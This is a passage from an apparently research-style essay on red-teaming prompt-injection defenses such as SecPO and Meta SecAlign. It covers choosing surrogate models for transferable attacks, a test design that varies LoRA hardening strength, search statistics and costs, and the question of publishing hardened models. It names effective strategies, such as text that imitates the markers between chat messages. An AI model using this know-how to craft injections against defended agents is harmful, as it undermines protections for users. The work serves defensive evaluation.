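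The attacks that still beat SecPO often present the unauthorised action as a step the user's own task requires. This approach did no better than average against the 13 models in the 2026 competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, where it succeeded in 3.1% of attempts, compared with 3.2% for attempts in general. The comparison is rough because it mixes crude attempts with polished ones.

The most misleading outcome is a search that finds nothing because the surrogate was too hard to attack. If a team keeps only the attacks that beat the surrogate, it may have none to send to the target, and zero successes there would not be evidence about the target's security. The search method matters too. In tests by Yin and colleagues, templates and search-based attacks did little against Meta-SecAlign-8B, but their trained attacker succeeded within ten tries in essentially every case. A team that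 had tried only the weaker methods could easily have concluded that the model was secure.

Low attack success can also mean that the hardening broke the model. *Meta SecAlign* describes a 70B model trained with the inserted instruction always at the end of the data. The model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against it, but it completed only 15.5% of the ordinary tasks. Varying the position during training raised task completion to 84.5%, with attacks succeeding 1.9% of the time. A team should therefore check that its surrogate can still complete ordinary tasks before drawing conclusions from its resistance to attacks.

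A red team should also send the best attempt from every search to the target, including those that failed on the surrogate. An attack that nearly beats a very robust surrogate may still beat a weaker target. SecPO's training similarly keeps the highest-scoring attack, whether or not it worked.

### A test with three versions of one model

A red team could test which surrogate suits a given target by building attacks on a standard, a mildly hardened and a heavily hardened version of one base model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) comes close to this design. It trains attackers directly against an undefended and two defended versions of each model and reports their success, which measures how well each version resists attack. A transfer test would also run every attack on one target that no attacker has practised on.

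The models already exist. Chen, Peng and colleagues released Meta-SecAlign and SecPO versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, along with their undefended counterparts. These could serve as the mild and heavy versions, but they differ in their loss and training attacks as well as in strength. A cleaner comparison would use a single hardened model and turn its hardening down. Both recipes leave the original weights $W$ alone and train a small addition to them, a method called LoRA:

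$$W_\alpha=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices, $r$ sets their size, and $\alpha$ is 8 during training. *Meta SecAlign* then lowered $\alpha$ without retraining. On Llama-3.3-70B, average attack success fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose towards 8, while usefulness hardly changed. A tester could set $\alpha$ to 0 for the standard version, 8 for the heavily hardened one, and a value in between for the mild one.

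The search has to use the same attack method, tasks and number of tries on each version. It should use all of its tries and keep the highest-scoring attempt, because a search that stops at the first success would end early on the standard version and keep a weak attack. The tester should also run each finished attack on the target several times, since the same attack can work once and then fail.

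About 200 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success on the target from 10% to 20%, at the 5% significance level. With 50 tasks, the rate would have to reach about 32% for the same chance of detection. Chen, Peng and colleagues put the cost of searching for attacks, with 800 tries on each of 80 cases, at under $200 when cheaper models write and judge the attacks, even if every search fails. At that price, 200 tasks on each of three versions would cost less than $1,500, plus the runs on the target.

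The tester should report the success rate on the target both per search and per attack that beat the surrogate, because the two rates can favour different surrogates. The table shows how, using made-up numbers for 200 searches on each version. It assumes for simplicity that no attack that failed on the surrogate works on the target.

| Surrogate | Beat the surrogate | Also beat the target | Per successful attack | Per search |
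|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 180 | 18 | 10% | 9% |
| Mildly hardened | 120 | 36 | 30% | 18% |
| Heavily hardened | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5% |

Someone with only one chance at the target would want an attack from the heavily hardened surrogate. A red team that wants to find the most weaknesses for its money would choose the mildly hardened one. The surrogates rank in the same order per try as per search, because every search has the same number of tries.

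The result would hold for the tested target and others like it. A team would benefit from repeating the test on a second target hardened to a different degree, because the best surrogate among image models changed with the target.

### Why a mixed panel is safer

Red teams often don't know how the target is defended, which makes it risky to rely on one surrogate. Suppose a team can send 100 attacks, and each has a 5% chance of working if it comes from the right kind of surrogate and a 0.1% chance if it comes from the wrong kind. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success is 99% when all 100 come from the right surrogate and about 10% when they all come from the wrong one. Sending 50 from each gives at least a 92% chance whichever surrogate is right. Compared with relying on one surrogate, splitting the attacks lowers the chance of success by about 7 percentage points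 if the team would have guessed right and raises it by more than 80 if it would have guessed wrong.

Extra surrogates also can't weaken the lower bound that a transfer test gives, but the panel needs variety because three hardened versions of one Llama model may all have the same blind spots. Dziemian and colleagues found that the most successful strategies differed between model families. Text that imitates the markers between messages worked especially well against GPT and Claude models, while the open-weight models were more susceptible to some strategies that did not rank near the top overall.

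A sensible panel would therefore include the three versions from the test above and at least one model from another family, preferably with a different type of defense. If the developer has disclosed how it hardened the target, the team can focus more on surrogates hardened the same way.

### Whether to publish hardened models

Red teams and attackers can both do all this with little effort because researchers have published hardened models. *Meta SecAlign* argues for openness on the grounds that outsiders had little to study that resembled a deployed system. Companies keep their defenses behind closed interfaces, and academics had mostly tested theirs on models of about 8 billion parameters. *Learning to Inject* calls Meta-SecAlign-70B the first open-source language model with a built-in defense against prompt injection. The *SecPO* paper adds that matched pairs of defended and undefended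 models let researchers study what the defensive training changes without repeating it.

Work since the release supports them. Outside teams broke Meta-SecAlign with several kinds of adaptive attack, and SecPO was designed to fix the weaknesses those attacks exposed. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* found the gap for delayed instructions. It also trained the released model further on 1,200 examples designed to close that gap, which nobody outside the company could have done with a closed model.

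*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* raises the opposing concern that even when a company keeps its defended model private, its general approach is often public, and attackers can use a published model of the same type as a surrogate. RL-Hammer shows that the risk extends to language models, since training against the public Meta-SecAlign-8B helped its attacker beat several commercial models. *Shared Vulnerabilities* recommends that developers build defenses with different weaknesses, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on another. It doesn't conclude that researchers should stop publishing, and its own code is public.

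How much a release helps attackers depends on what they could make themselves. Anyone with the Meta-SecAlign recipe can harden an 8-billion-parameter model in under four GPU-hours, so withholding those weights would protect very little. SecPO's saved attacks help attackers more, because they save the user 288 GPU-hours and millions of calls to other models. They save defenders the same work, and the sample in the paper is meant to elicit only a harmless anagram.

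Chen, Peng and colleagues would rather restrict the models that write attacks. They report that recent Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mercury models refuse to help, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still help. If attackers had only weaker models and defenders kept authorised access to stronger ones, defenders could train against better attacks than they would face. That advantage would be modest as long as capable open-weight models will write attacks. The paper's own attack software is also public and runs on inexpensive models that don't refuse.

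The organisers of the 2026 competition chose a compromise. Dziemian and colleagues published the software for running the scenarios, but not the full set of attacks. They released 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL but no closed model, and described the most widely effective templates only in outline. Each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISI received everything. Other researchers can ask the organisers to test a model on the full benchmark.

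This keeps the most dangerous attacks out of circulation, but it limits what outsiders can learn from the public set. The organisers chose those 95 attacks because they had failed on closed models, so a low success rate on a closed model is no evidence that it is secure. The filter is also imperfect, because the organisers ran each attack only once per model. If the runs were independent, an attack with a 5% chance of succeeding against each of the ten closed models in the reruns would fail on all of them about 60% of the time, and so could have ended up in the public set.
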